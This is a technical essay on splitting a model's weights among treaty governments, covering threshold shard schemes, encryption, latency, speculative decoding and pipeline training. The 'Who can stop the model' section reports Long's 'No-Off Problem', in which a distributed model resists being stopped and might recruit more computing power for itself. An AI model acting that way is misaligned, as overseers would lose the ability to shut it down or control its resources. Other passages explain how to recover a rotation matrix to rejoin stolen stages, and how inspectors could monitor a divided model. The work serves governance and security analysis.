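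For ordinary breakdowns, the best remedy is probably a second building in the same country that runs the same stage. If each building works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the stage works 99.99% of the time. A model with nine such stages would be down for about eight hours a year, instead of 32 days with one building per stage. A government that seized both buildings would still have only that stage's layers. A second building doesn't help if a war or blackout affects the whole country, or if its government pulls out. In those cases, the other partners need a threshold that lets them run the model without that country.

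### What a threshold reveals when the shards are plain

Under a k-of-n rule, any k sites must have all of the weights between them. At most k − 1 sites can therefore lack any given shard, because k sites that all lacked it couldn't run the model. The largest groups that the rule is supposed to exclude have k − 1 sites. Such a group is missing a shard only if all of its members lack it. Since no more than k − 1 sites lack the shard, at most one group of that size can be missing it.

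There are C(n, k − 1) such groups, and no two of them are missing the same shard. The fractions of the model that they are missing therefore add up to at most 1, and at least one group is missing no more than the average:

smallest missing fraction ≤ 1 / C(n, k − 1)

The partners can bring every group up to this limit by cutting the model into C(n, k − 1) equal shards, matching each shard with a different group of k − 1 sites, and giving the shard to every site outside that group. With three sites and a threshold of two, each group is a single site. Site A gets shards 2 and 3, site B gets 1 and 3, and site C gets 1 and 2. Any two sites together hold the whole model, and each site alone lacks a third of it.

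| Threshold | Shards | Each site holds | Largest excluded group | That group lacks | Total storage, in full copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 67% | 1 site | 33% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 60% | 2 sites | 10% | 3 |
| 6 of 9 | 126 | 44% | 5 sites | 0.8% | 4 |

The 6-of-9 rule still gives some protection if one site is seized, because that site would lack 56% of the weights. It protects much less against governments that work together, since two sites combined lack 28%, three lack 12%, four lack 4%, and five lack 0.8%. In a nine-stage pipeline without a threshold, one site lacks 89% of the weights and five sites combined lack 44%.

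If Forethought's nine founders divided a model the size of Kimi K3 in this way, the five in the Five Eyes would together lack about 22 billion parameters, fewer than an average layer contains. The formula counts missing weights, not how hard they are to replace, but replacing part of one layer would probably take far less training than replacing half of the model.

The partners could make the shards unequal if some groups worried them more than others. For example, they could put 20% of the weights in the shard that the Five Eyes countries lack. The other 125 groups of five would then each lack 0.64% of the weights on average. Withholding more of the model from one group always means withholding less from others, because the missing fractions can't add up to more than the whole model.

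This way of distributing pieces comes from cryptography. Tochikubo, in *Efficient Secret Sharing Schemes Realizing General Access Structures*, credits it to a scheme that Ito, Saito and Nishizeki proposed in 1987. In the cryptographic version, a single missing piece keeps the whole secret hidden. *Cryptographic protocols based on Nielsen transformations* (2015) gives an example in which any three of four participants can recover a secret. A dealer creates six numbers and gives three to each participant, so that any two participants together lack exactly one number. The secret is a sum with one term for each of the six numbers, so a pair can't calculate it. If the terms are random and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number, every possible secret remains equally likely. By contrast, two governments that lacked one of six shards of a model would still have the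 other five sixths of its weights.

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1993) proved in *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* that the method can also implement a very general class of rules about which groups can recover a secret, including rules that don't simply count members. This matters for Forethought's plan, where the rules for decrypting the weights and for voting differ. The US has enough votes to block any major decision, but six other founders could decrypt the weights without the US.

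A rule that required the US and any five other founders would be closer to the voting rule, but it would take 71 plain shards. The group of all eight other founders would lack one shard, and each of the 70 possible groups of the US and four others would lack a different one. At least one of these 71 groups would therefore lack no more than about 1.4% of the weights, so a more complicated rule doesn't solve the problem.

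### Encrypting the shards

Encryption solves the problem while the model is in storage. The partners can encrypt every shard, give each site a full set of the encrypted shards, and split the keys with Shamir's scheme so that any six governments can recover them. Five governments could not read any of the weights, even if they pooled everything they had. Losing any three sites would do no lasting damage, because the other six would each have the full encrypted set and could recover the keys together.

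Running the model requires giving up some of this protection, unless the sites compute on shares, which takes minutes per token. If six sites run the model as a pipeline, the members can give each site only the keys to its own sixth of the layers. A state that seized one of these sites while it was running would find a sixth of the weights unencrypted in memory and the rest encrypted, compared with 44% unencrypted under the earlier 6-of-9 arrangement. If one of the six sites failed, the members could release its keys to one of the three idle sites.

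However, a site can keep whatever it decrypts, and it is very hard for a government to prove that it has deleted every copy of a file. If every possible group of six runs the model at some point over several years of outages and replacements, and each government secretly keeps all the layers it decrypts, then any six governments will have all the weights unencrypted. The formula would then apply again, and at least one group of five would lack no more than 0.8% of the weights, so encryption would only have delayed the leak. The members could prevent this by giving each site the keys to the same stage every time, but then no other site could take over if that site failed.

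Pluralis's technique of altering the weights at intervals would make the old copies harder to use. At each boundary between stages, the software multiplies the activations by a random matrix and builds the inverse of that matrix into the next stage. The output of the model stays the same, but a stage that someone kept from March no longer fits a stage from June. Long and colleagues also describe a way around this. If the same text passes through the model in both months, the activations at a given boundary satisfy:

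X(June) = X(March) T

Here T is the matrix that connects the two versions. An attacker who recorded both sets of activations could calculate T with ordinary algebra and join the stages. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to defend against, because the attacker would need identical inputs at both times. A government that hosted a stage and was also a customer could get these more easily, by sending the same prompts in March and June. For a model as wide as Kimi K3, 7,168 tokens would be enough if their activations were linearly independent (none was a combination of the others). The partners would need a defence designed for this case.

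A member also can't take back its key once a site has used it. Six members must consent before the model can start, but a member that later withdraws its consent can't make the others delete what they have already decrypted. It can only stop running its own part of the model.

### Who can stop the model

If any k of n sites can run the model, stopping it takes n − k + 1 sites. With nine sites, each under a different government, one government can stop the model if all nine sites are needed, but four must refuse at the same time if any six are enough. The threshold that keeps the model running through three site outages therefore also prevents three governments from stopping it.

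Long considers an extreme version of this, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". In a centralised company, a few people can order staff to cut the power to the servers. A model spread across an open network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to run all its parts. To stop it, the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time, even though they earn money from it, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to profit. Long adds that a model able to influence people might recruit more computing power for itself.

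Replicas make such a network hard to stop. Suppose a model has ten stages, with 20 machines running each, and every machine has a 50% chance of going offline. The chance that at least one stage loses all 20 machines is only about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who knew which 20 machines ran a particular stage could stop the model by disabling them, but the protocol that Long and colleagues describe assigns machines to stages at random and doesn't reveal the assignments.

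Long suggests that outsiders might still be able to disrupt a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining it and contributing false gradients, but only if the network checked participants' work poorly. If checking were nearly perfect and took few resources, he writes, physical action such as disrupting communications might be the only option left. He still argues that open networks would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because their training would be transparent and control over them less concentrated.

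In a treaty project with a few named sites and no replicas, by contrast, the partners know where every stage is, nobody can add a site without their agreement, and any one government can stop the model immediately. A government keeps this veto if its stage is copied to a second building in the same country, because it controls both buildings. If the stage is copied to another country, the model stops only if both governments refuse to run that stage.

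The veto is also harder to defeat than the kill switches in Forethought's plan. A state that controls a building might find a way to disable the switch inside it, but seizing the site on its own territory wouldn't force a foreign site to process activations.

Long's point about money still applies to governments, which may be reluctant to stop a model that their economies depend on, but only one of them has to be willing. The greater danger may be that a government tries to win concessions on something else by threatening to stop the model. Partners that relied on the model for hospitals or defence would then press for replicas abroad, and any government whose stage had a foreign replica could no longer stop the model alone. Stopping the model also doesn't destroy it, because each site still has its layers on disk, and a determined partner could start training replacements for the others.

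### Inspecting a model that no one has in full

Dividing the weights also makes it harder to check whether a model is safe. Long and colleagues concede that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which hinders safety evaluations such as looking for unwanted correlations in the activations. They warn that the design could help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together, enforce usage policies, and continuously log measurements that outsiders can check, but they don't describe in detail how this would work.

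Governments could test a divided model more easily than an anonymous network could, because they know who runs each stage and can write inspection rights into the treaty. Some tests need no access to the weights. An inspector can send the model thousands of prompts and study the answers, as with any other model. The partners would also need to know that the model under test was the one in use. Each site could publish a cryptographic hash of its layers, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The hash wouldn't prove that the machines were running those layers, so inspectors from other countries would have to watch the operators load them.

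The sites must cooperate to inspect the inside of the model. Researchers often train a small program called a probe to detect something in the activations of a single layer, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. One site can run a probe on its own layers and report the result. To follow a line of reasoning through the whole model, inspectors need activations from every site for the same prompt. To test whether further training would undo the model's safeguards, all the sites would have to train it together, passing gradients backwards as Alice and Bob do.

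The inspectors must also be able to trust what each site reports. Long proposes checking work on an open network by repeating a sample of the calculations and allowing for small differences, since rounding can make the same layer give slightly different results on the same data. But repeating a site's calculations requires its weights, which the split is meant to keep from other countries. Foreign inspectors would therefore have to repeat the calculations inside the host country's data centre, on machines they had checked, and leave without copying the layers.

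Collecting activations creates a further risk, because the record would contain the inputs and outputs of every stage. Someone who lacked one stage would want this data to train a replacement by distillation, in which new layers learn to imitate the old ones. In a model with the dimensions of Kimi K3, the outputs of all 93 layers come to about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens. To limit this risk, the sites should keep the raw activations and send the inspectors only the results of tests that all the partners have approved. An inspector who noticed something unexpected would then need the partners' approval again before looking further.

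## The cost of distance: latency and bandwidth

A pipeline split needs fewer border crossings than the other practical ways of dividing a model, but each token still has to pass through every site before the next one can start. How much this slows the model depends on the connections' latency, which is the time a message takes to arrive, and their bandwidth, which is the amount of data they can carry per second. Governments can buy more bandwidth, but the speed of light in glass limits how far they can reduce latency. Distance therefore makes each user wait longer, although the system as a whole can produce almost as much text as a single data centre.

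### How long one token takes

For a pipeline with n sites, the time per token is:

T = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here cᵢ is the computing time at site i and dᵢ is the one-way delay from site i to the next. The last delay, dₙ, is the time to send the chosen token back to the first site. None of these times overlap for a single request, because each site needs the activations from the site before it. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) reports the same problem among connected servers, where the delay grows with the number of stages.

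Suppose a model has one stage in Virginia, one in Frankfurt and one in Tokyo. The shortest loop through all three is about 27,000 km. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the loop takes at least 135 milliseconds. Each token requires a full loop, so one request could get no more than about 7 tokens per second, even with infinitely fast chips. That is tolerable for a short answer, but many models now write a long chain of reasoning first, and a chain of 50,000 tokens would take nearly two hours.

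Real cables don't follow the shortest path, and equipment along the way adds delay. Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between its Azure cloud data centres. In June 2025, a round trip took about 94 milliseconds between Virginia and Frankfurt, 219 between Frankfurt and Tokyo, and 164 between Tokyo and Virginia. One trip around the loop would take half the sum, or about 238 milliseconds. The Frankfurt–Tokyo leg takes more than twice its theoretical minimum, probably because the shortest path crosses Russia and the cables go another way.

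The table uses the same measurements for other groups of sites. It leaves out computing time, so the speeds are upper limits.

| Sites in the pipeline | Network delay per token | Most tokens per second for one request | Network delay for 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, Paris, London | 20 ms | 50 | 17 minutes |
| Virginia, Frankfurt | 94 ms | 11 | 1.3 hours |
| Virginia, Frankfurt, Tokyo | 238 ms | 4.2 | 3.3 hours |
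| One site in each of Forethought's nine founding countries | 345 ms | 2.9 | 4.8 hours |

The nine-country figure assumes a sensible order: Canada, the US, the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and back to Canada. Alphabetical order would raise the delay to about 840 milliseconds. Researchers have written software to choose the order and the number of layers at each site, as in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025). Some of this software leaves out sites with slow connections, which a treaty project couldn't do if each member was supposed to hold a necessary part.

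Placing the sites in neighbouring countries can keep the delay short. A loop through Frankfurt, Paris and London adds only 20 milliseconds, while computing one token already takes tens of milliseconds. But neighbouring countries are also more likely to be in the same war or blackout, and their governments are more likely to act together.

### Why total output need not fall

While one request travels from Virginia to Frankfurt, the chips in Virginia can work on others. If each of the three sites takes 10 milliseconds to process a group of requests, a trip around the loop takes 30 milliseconds of computing and 238 of travel, or 268 in total. With about 27 groups in the loop, a new group reaches each site as it finishes the last one, so no site sits idle.

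Engineers call these groups micro-batches. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, tested them with a 30-billion-parameter model on three GPUs. Micro-batches raised total output by 5.3% when the connections carried 250 megabits per second, and by 39.5% when they carried only 20. Some chips still sit idle while the first group moves through the pipeline and while the last one leaves it. But this idle time is fixed, as *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, so it matters less as the number of groups grows.

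A simple formula gives the number of requests that are between sites at any moment:

requests in transit = tokens per second × network delay per token

With a delay of 135 milliseconds, the theoretical minimum, 10,000 requests in transit would produce about 74,000 tokens per second. With the measured delay of 238 milliseconds, they would produce about 42,000, and returning to 74,000 would require about 17,600 requests in transit. The partners can make up for a longer delay by serving more requests at once, as long as they have enough users and memory.

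This takes little bandwidth. Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, passes on 16,384 numbers per token, or 32 kilobytes at two bytes each. At 74,000 tokens per second, the Virginia–Frankfurt and Frankfurt–Tokyo connections would each carry about 19 gigabits per second. The Tokyo–Virginia connection carries only the chosen tokens, less than a megabyte per second. A large modern undersea cable can carry roughly ten thousand times what either of the busier connections would need. Kimi K3 would need less than half as much bandwidth per token as Llama because its layers are narrower.

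Pluralis's technique of altering the weights at intervals adds little latency or traffic. Long and colleagues found that a change every 30 seconds increased latency by 3% and traffic by 0.1% during inference, although they tested it only on models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

### Memory and long prompts

Each request in transit takes up memory at every site, because the sites must keep its key-value cache until the request returns. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, put the cache at 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token request to a model with 175 billion parameters. 10,000 such requests would need 96 terabytes.

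Newer models reduce this by sharing parts of the cache between attention heads. Llama 3.1 405B needs about half a megabyte of cache per token, so 10,000 requests of 2,048 tokens would take up about 10.6 terabytes. That is still 13 times the size of the model's weights at two bytes per parameter, and would fill about 130 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A request with a 50,000-token chain of reasoning needs about 26 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would need about 260 terabytes.

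Keeping many requests open at once may be the largest financial cost of distance, since a single data centre could produce the same number of tokens with far fewer. Chen and colleagues saved GPU memory by moving the requests' caches to ordinary computer memory and doing part of the attention calculation there, which let them run the 30-billion-parameter model on two GPUs instead of three. On their slowest connections, this also raised output by about 22%, because the data made one fewer hop. Governments could use the same method to save memory, but removing a hop would mean dropping a country from the arrangement.

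Processing a prompt across distant sites is easier than generating an answer, because the model already has all the prompt's tokens and can process them together, incurring the network delay only once. A 100,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 405B produces about 3.3 gigabytes of activations at each border, which take 2.6 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. A site can send the first part while it computes the rest, so the user would notice a shorter delay.

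But prompts add to the traffic. If users send ten tokens for every token they receive, the busier connections must carry about 210 gigabits per second instead of 19. A government project could still afford this, but it is far more than an ordinary office connection can carry.

### Splits that cross the border within every layer

Using a tensor split between countries would make a model too slow for almost any purpose. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and a tensor split needs two exchanges per layer, or 252 per token. Virginia and Frankfurt are about 6,500 km apart, so each exchange takes at least 32.5 milliseconds, even if both sites send their results at the same moment. At that speed, one token takes at least 8 seconds. At the delay Microsoft measured, a token takes nearly 12 seconds and a 500-token answer more than an hour and a half.

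An expert split has the same problem. The earlier 80-layer example needs about 80 round trips per token, which would take 7.5 seconds between Virginia and Frankfurt. Processing many requests together would keep the chips busier with either split, but no user would get an answer sooner.

The partners can still combine the two methods. Chen and colleagues' BloomBee system, for example, uses a pipeline between sites and splits tensors between the GPUs at each site.

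### Speeds that researchers have measured

Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, an early demonstration that volunteers could run a large model together over the internet. In one test, they split the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 among three servers with inexpensive T4 GPUs. It produced 2.29 tokens per second when the simulated round trip took less than 5 milliseconds. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second did not change the speed for short sequences, but raising the round trip to 100 milliseconds reduced it to 1.57 tokens per second. Each token then took 200 milliseconds longer, as the formula predicts for four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user through the three servers and back.

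BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, produced 0.83 tokens per second when it ran on 14 small servers in Europe and North America. It produced only 2.46 tokens per second on three A100 GPUs inside one machine, so distance wasn't the only reason the distributed run was slow.

In a more recent test, Cunningham divided a 7-billion-parameter model between a GPU on his premises and one in the cloud, with a round trip of about 78 milliseconds. Each token took 120 milliseconds, of which the network accounted for 64%. The system produced 8.3 tokens per second, compared with about 39 when the local GPU ran the whole model. Cunningham estimated that Llama 3.1 405B would produce 3 to 5 tokens per second over a similar connection, but he didn't test it.

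He also found that the distance between sites can be a poor predictor of delay. He rented GPUs in Texas from two cloud companies, but one of them sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round-trip time from 80–100 milliseconds to 200–400 and cut the speed to 1.2 tokens per second. Governments would therefore need to control the route as well as the location of the sites, for example by leasing their own fibre.

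Chen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model on single GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, over connections of 280 to 643 megabits per second. With 32 requests at a time, BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second in total, or about 3.4 per request, compared with a total of 89 for Petals on the same equipment. Consistent with the formulas, the total was reasonable but every individual request was slow.

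Limited bandwidth can also cause delays. In another test, Chen and colleagues compared three GPUs in one data centre with three spread across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The share of time spent on the network was 18% in the data centre and 57% across the three states. One connection carried only 76.5 megabits per second. At the speeds they measured, sending the 416-kilobyte batches would take about 55 of the 58 milliseconds of network time. Connections built for a treaty project wouldn't have this problem.

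In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) split the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 across four small computers in Intel's cloud. All messages went through a relay, and a round trip between machines took about 32 milliseconds. The system produced 1.74 tokens per second.

| Test | Model | Where it ran | Tokens per second for each request |
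|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Three servers, simulated 100 ms round trip | 1.6 |
| Borzunov and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.8 |
| Cunningham | Mistral, 7 billion | Two sites, about 78 ms round trip | 8.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA, 30 billion | California, New Jersey and Canada | 3.4, with 32 requests at once |
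| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Four computers connected through a relay | 1.7 |

All of these tests used far weaker hardware than a government would, and none of the models was close to the size of Kimi K3. The tests are still good evidence that a divided model can run over long distances and that its delays add up as expected. But their speeds are a poor guide to how fast a treaty project's model would run, because better chips would cut the computing time without changing the network delay.

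### Drafting several tokens at once

The best way to reduce the delay is to get more than one token from each trip around the loop. Speculative decoding does this with a second, much smaller model, called the draft model, which works as follows:

1. The draft model writes several tokens, such as ten, at one site. No data crosses a border during this step.
2. The sites run all ten through the large model in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. This gives the large model's own probabilities for each position.
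3. The software accepts the drafted tokens in order until it rejects one. It then adds one token from the large model and starts a new draft.

This doesn't have to lower the quality of the text. Let q be the probability that the draft model gave a token and p the probability that the large model gives it. The software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement at random from the tokens whose probability the draft model set too low, each with a chance proportional to its p − q.

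For example, suppose the draft model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, while the large model gives them 45% and 55%. The software accepts a drafted "yes" three quarters of the time, so "yes" comes out in 45% of cases. It accepts every drafted "no" (40% of cases) and replaces every rejected "yes" (15%) with "no", so "no" comes out in 55%. Both figures match the large model's probabilities, and *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes that the checking step preserves them in general.

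If each pass yields *a* tokens on average, the network delay per token falls from *D* to *D/a*. In *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) typically got three to four accepted tokens per pass and made inference up to about 2.6 times as fast. They ran 8-billion-parameter models on servers with very fast connections, so their results are better evidence of how many tokens the large model accepts than of performance over long distances. With four tokens per pass, the network delay for Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo would fall from 238 to about 60 milliseconds per token. The total network delay for a 50,000-token chain would then be 50 minutes instead of 3.3 hours.

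Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, because one rejection makes all the later tokens in the draft useless. If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the draft has γ tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is:

a = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

This assumes the chance is the same for every token. With α = 0.8, a draft of ten tokens yields about 4.6 tokens per pass, and a draft of any length yields at most 5. A better draft model therefore helps more than a longer draft.

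Berenbaum and Venkatachalam tested how much delay this hides, using a draft model with 1 billion parameters. With a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds per hop, drafting ten tokens at a time raised the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2.77 to 11.30 tokens per second. On a local network, the best improvement was only 1.44-fold, because there was much less delay to hide. For the 70-billion-parameter model, drafting ten tokens raised the speed from 1.74 to 5.42 tokens per second, but drafting 15 lowered it again to 4.76.

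They also had to stop the last machine from sending its probabilities for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, about half a megabyte per position. With two machines connected through the relay, sending only the most likely token and its probability raised the combined speed for two users from 2.80 to 22.88 tokens per second. This works when the software always picks the most likely token, as it did in their tests. If it samples from the probabilities instead, the checking needs more information.

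Drafting increases the traffic because the sites also send activations for tokens they later reject, though this matters less on fast connections. Chen and colleagues found that drafting raised output by 12.5% in a data centre and by 1% at 500 megabits per second, but cut it from 95 to 75 tokens per second at 250 megabits. In the 70-billion-parameter test, each pass handled 11 positions and yielded about 7.5 tokens, so the sites sent roughly 1.5 times as much data per token. At that ratio, the earlier Llama 3.1 405B example would need about 28 gigabits per second instead of 19.

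### What a drafting site gives away

The whole draft model has to be at one site, since splitting it would bring back the delay it is meant to avoid. A state that seizes that site gets a small but complete model. If the partners distilled the draft model to imitate the large one, more of its tokens will probably be accepted, but it will also be more valuable to steal. They could avoid this added risk by using a small model whose weights are already public, as long as it has the same vocabulary as the large model.

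Another option is to draft without a second model. Cunningham reused short token sequences that the system had produced in earlier calculations. This gave only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per pass on average and raised the speed of his 7-billion-parameter model from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens per second. The method did better on code, which is repetitive, but it wouldn't hide much of the delay between continents.

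Some ways of making drafting more efficient would weaken the split. BloomBee includes a small component that estimates the full model's next-token probabilities from the first site's activations, and uses the estimates to discard unpromising drafts before sending them on. This cuts the number of drafted tokens it sends by 60% while keeping 96% of the acceptance rate. In a model divided between governments, this component would let the first site turn its activations into text without the other sites' layers. The text might be poor, especially if the first site had few layers, but a state that seized the site would have a working model that it could train further.

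Song and colleagues gained some extra speed by checking unimportant tokens less strictly. The output no longer follows the large model exactly, and with loose settings the score on a coding test fell from 85% to about 80%. Partners that had tested the large model for safety would have a further reason to avoid this, because the system in use would behave somewhat differently from the one they tested.

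### Which uses can tolerate the delay

Batch work suits a divided model best. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for jobs such as processing large collections of documents, where users care about the total output, not how quickly each answer arrives. *TD-Pipe* (2025) adds another use, generating sample answers to train other models, and also presents pipelines as more promising for high output than for quick responses. Governments could use a divided model to translate archives, search scientific papers or check large amounts of software for flaws, with thousands of requests running in parallel.

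Chat is also possible. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam treat 5 tokens per second as the minimum for interactive use. The loop through Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo falls just short of this without drafting and should exceed it with drafting. If drafting yields four tokens per pass, the network delay for a 500-token answer would fall from two minutes to about 30 seconds. Users would wait much longer for the first word of the answer if the model reasoned for thousands of tokens first.

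Long tasks in which each step depends on the one before are much less suited to a model split across countries. An AI agent that wrote a million tokens in sequence would spend 2.8 days on network delay, or about 17 hours if each pass produced four tokens. At 30 milliseconds per token, a single site would need about 8 hours for the entire task. Running more agents at once would get more tasks done but wouldn't finish any one of them sooner. The delay matters more as people give AI systems longer jobs, such as writing and testing a large program.

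The delay would be most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a government used the divided model to respond to a cyberattack, while the attacker had an equally capable model at one site that produced a token every 30 milliseconds. Without drafting, the defender's model would take about nine times as long to produce each token. If both sides used drafting, the gap would narrow to roughly four times, because drafting helps the attacker's model much less. The partners might prepare by letting each government keep a smaller, complete model for emergencies. If that model wasn't good enough, they would be under strong pressure to reassemble the large one at a single site, at a time when relations between governments might be at their worst.

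## Whether the whole model ever exists in one place

A complete copy of the model may already exist, so partners who want a faster model in a crisis may not need to reassemble the divided one. Developers normally train a model at one site and save it in full many times during training, so dividing it afterwards leaves whole copies behind. To avoid this, the partners would have to divide the model before training starts and keep it divided. Engineers have trained models of around 10 billion parameters in pieces over ordinary internet connections, but they haven't yet fully trained a very large model this way.

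### Copies left over from ordinary training

Large training runs break down often. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Pluralis's training system, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. To avoid starting again each time, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a set of files with everything they need to resume.

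A checkpoint contains the model's weights and usually two running averages for each weight, which the training software uses to decide how far to adjust it. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with as many parameters as Kimi K3 would take up about 34 terabytes, which fits on two large hard disks. A state that seized a checkpoint would gain more than if it seized the finished weights alone, because it could continue training where the developer stopped. Even a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training would probably be nearly as capable as the final model.

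More copies appear after training. Engineers adapt the model to particular tasks, compress it to run on cheaper chips, give it to internal testers and back it up. Many developers also use distillation to produce smaller models that imitate the large one. A distilled model doesn't contain the large model's weights, but it is complete and may have much of the same ability, and splitting the large model doesn't protect it.

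Distillation is a risk even if the large model has never existed in one piece, because anyone who can use it can collect its answers and train another model on them. The partners could limit how much text each government takes from the model, but this would restrict bulk work, the use a divided model is best suited to.

Proving that the leftover copies had been deleted would be as hard as proving that decrypted layers had been. Inspectors can watch a government destroy only the disks they know about, and an engineer who once worked at the site may have kept a copy.

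The leftover copies would mostly be in the country that trained the model. In Forethought's plan, that would probably be the US, so splitting the model after training would restrain every member except the US, whose defection the encryption is meant to guard against.

The partners could make old copies less valuable by continuing to train the model after dividing it. If the divided model improved a lot, a government with last year's complete version would be well behind. That government would still have a working model, though, and could train it further on its own chips.

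### Why DiLoCo puts a full copy at every site

Most attempts to train a model across distant sites use data parallelism. Every site has the whole model and trains it on different text, and the sites regularly average what they have learned. In the basic version, they average their gradients after every step:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Each gradient has one number per weight. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each site would have to send at least 5.6 terabytes per step at two bytes per number, which takes more than seven minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

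DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes this exchange much rarer. Each site trains its copy alone for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their total weight changes, apply the average to the shared model, and start the next round from the updated model. Senghaas (2025) gives 500 steps as the usual interval and notes that every participant has to store a full copy of the model.

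Later versions compress the changes before sending them, but every site still has all the weights. Cruz's *Orion-100B* names three well-known runs of this type, INTELLECT-1, Psyche Consilience and Covenant-72B, in which every participant had the full model. If three countries trained a model with DiLoCo, each government could seize a complete copy in its own country, whereas only one government could do so if the model were trained at a single site.

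Fully sharded data parallelism, another common method, stores only a part of every layer on each chip. But as Long explains, each chip collects the missing parts from the others whenever it needs them for a calculation. If the method ran across borders, the weights of every layer would pass through every participating country, whose government could record them.

DiLoCo could still be useful inside one country. If a government runs the same pipeline stage in two buildings as a precaution against breakdowns, both copies have to stay the same during training. The buildings can do this by exchanging changes to that stage only. *Orion-100B* describes a run with three copies of each stage that synchronise only with each other. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), groups of participants each form one replica, with each participant running one stage. A treaty project would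 also need a rule that each country's buildings always run the same stage.

### Training a model in pieces

Pipeline training extends the method that Martic and colleagues illustrated with Alice and Bob, in which activations go forward and gradients come back. Suppose sites A, B and C hold the first, middle and last layers. Each site can start its own layers with random weights, so nobody has the whole model even at the beginning.

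Site B, in the middle, has to handle traffic in both directions. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were, let θ₂ be B's weights, and let X₁ and X₂ be the activations that A and B send forward. B calculates two things from the gradients that C sends back:

∂L/∂θ₂ = (∂X₂/∂θ₂)ᵀ ∂L/∂X₂
∂L/∂X₁ = (∂X₂/∂X₁)ᵀ ∂L/∂X₂

B uses the first to adjust its own weights and never sends it off-site. B sends the second to A, which uses it to adjust its own weights. In both directions, the data crossing the border has one number for each activation, however many weights the sites have.

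This is still a lot of data for a home internet connection. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a 7.5-billion-parameter model that passes on 67 megabytes of activations for a text of about 4,000 tokens. Sending them takes about 5 seconds at 100 megabits per second, and a training run involves at least hundreds of thousands of such passes.

Compressing the activations is difficult because every later layer builds on them, so small errors accumulate. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids these errors by changing the model's design so that each layer's contribution is restricted to a small set of directions that all the sites know. If the activations have d numbers but the contributions use k directions, a site can send k numbers and its neighbour can reconstruct all d. Pluralis used this method in its 8.6-billion-parameter run to send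 about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120.

Ramasinghe and colleagues used compression of up to 100-fold to train models with billions of parameters over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. The models learned as well as ones trained over 100-gigabit connections. *SENTINEL* (2026) gives 60 megabits per second as the minimum for training across four regions with the same method.

Governments could probably do without the compression. To train a model as wide as Kimi K3 on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, they would have to process about 2.3 million tokens per second. At two bytes per activation, about 265 gigabits per second would cross each border in each direction. According to *ResBM* (2026), a typical connection between servers inside a data centre carries about 300 gigabits per second. One large undersea cable can carry several hundred times as much as the governments would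 need.

Distance also slows a model less in training than in use, because the text already exists and the sites can process millions of tokens before they update the weights. With stages in Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo, sending activations forward and gradients back takes about 313 milliseconds at the speeds Microsoft measured. A training step of 30 million tokens takes about 13 seconds at the rate above, so the distance adds only about 2.4%.

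Larger models also need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the number of activations at each border but roughly quadruples the computation per layer.

### The largest runs so far

The table lists the main pipeline runs over the internet. In all of them, each machine had only one stage of the model.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Connections | Compared with a single cluster |
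|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion tokens | As slow as 80 megabits per second | Not given |
| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | At least 200 megabits per second, at most 80 ms latency | 63% as efficient |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | Median 856 megabits per second up, 1,322 down | About 65% as fast |
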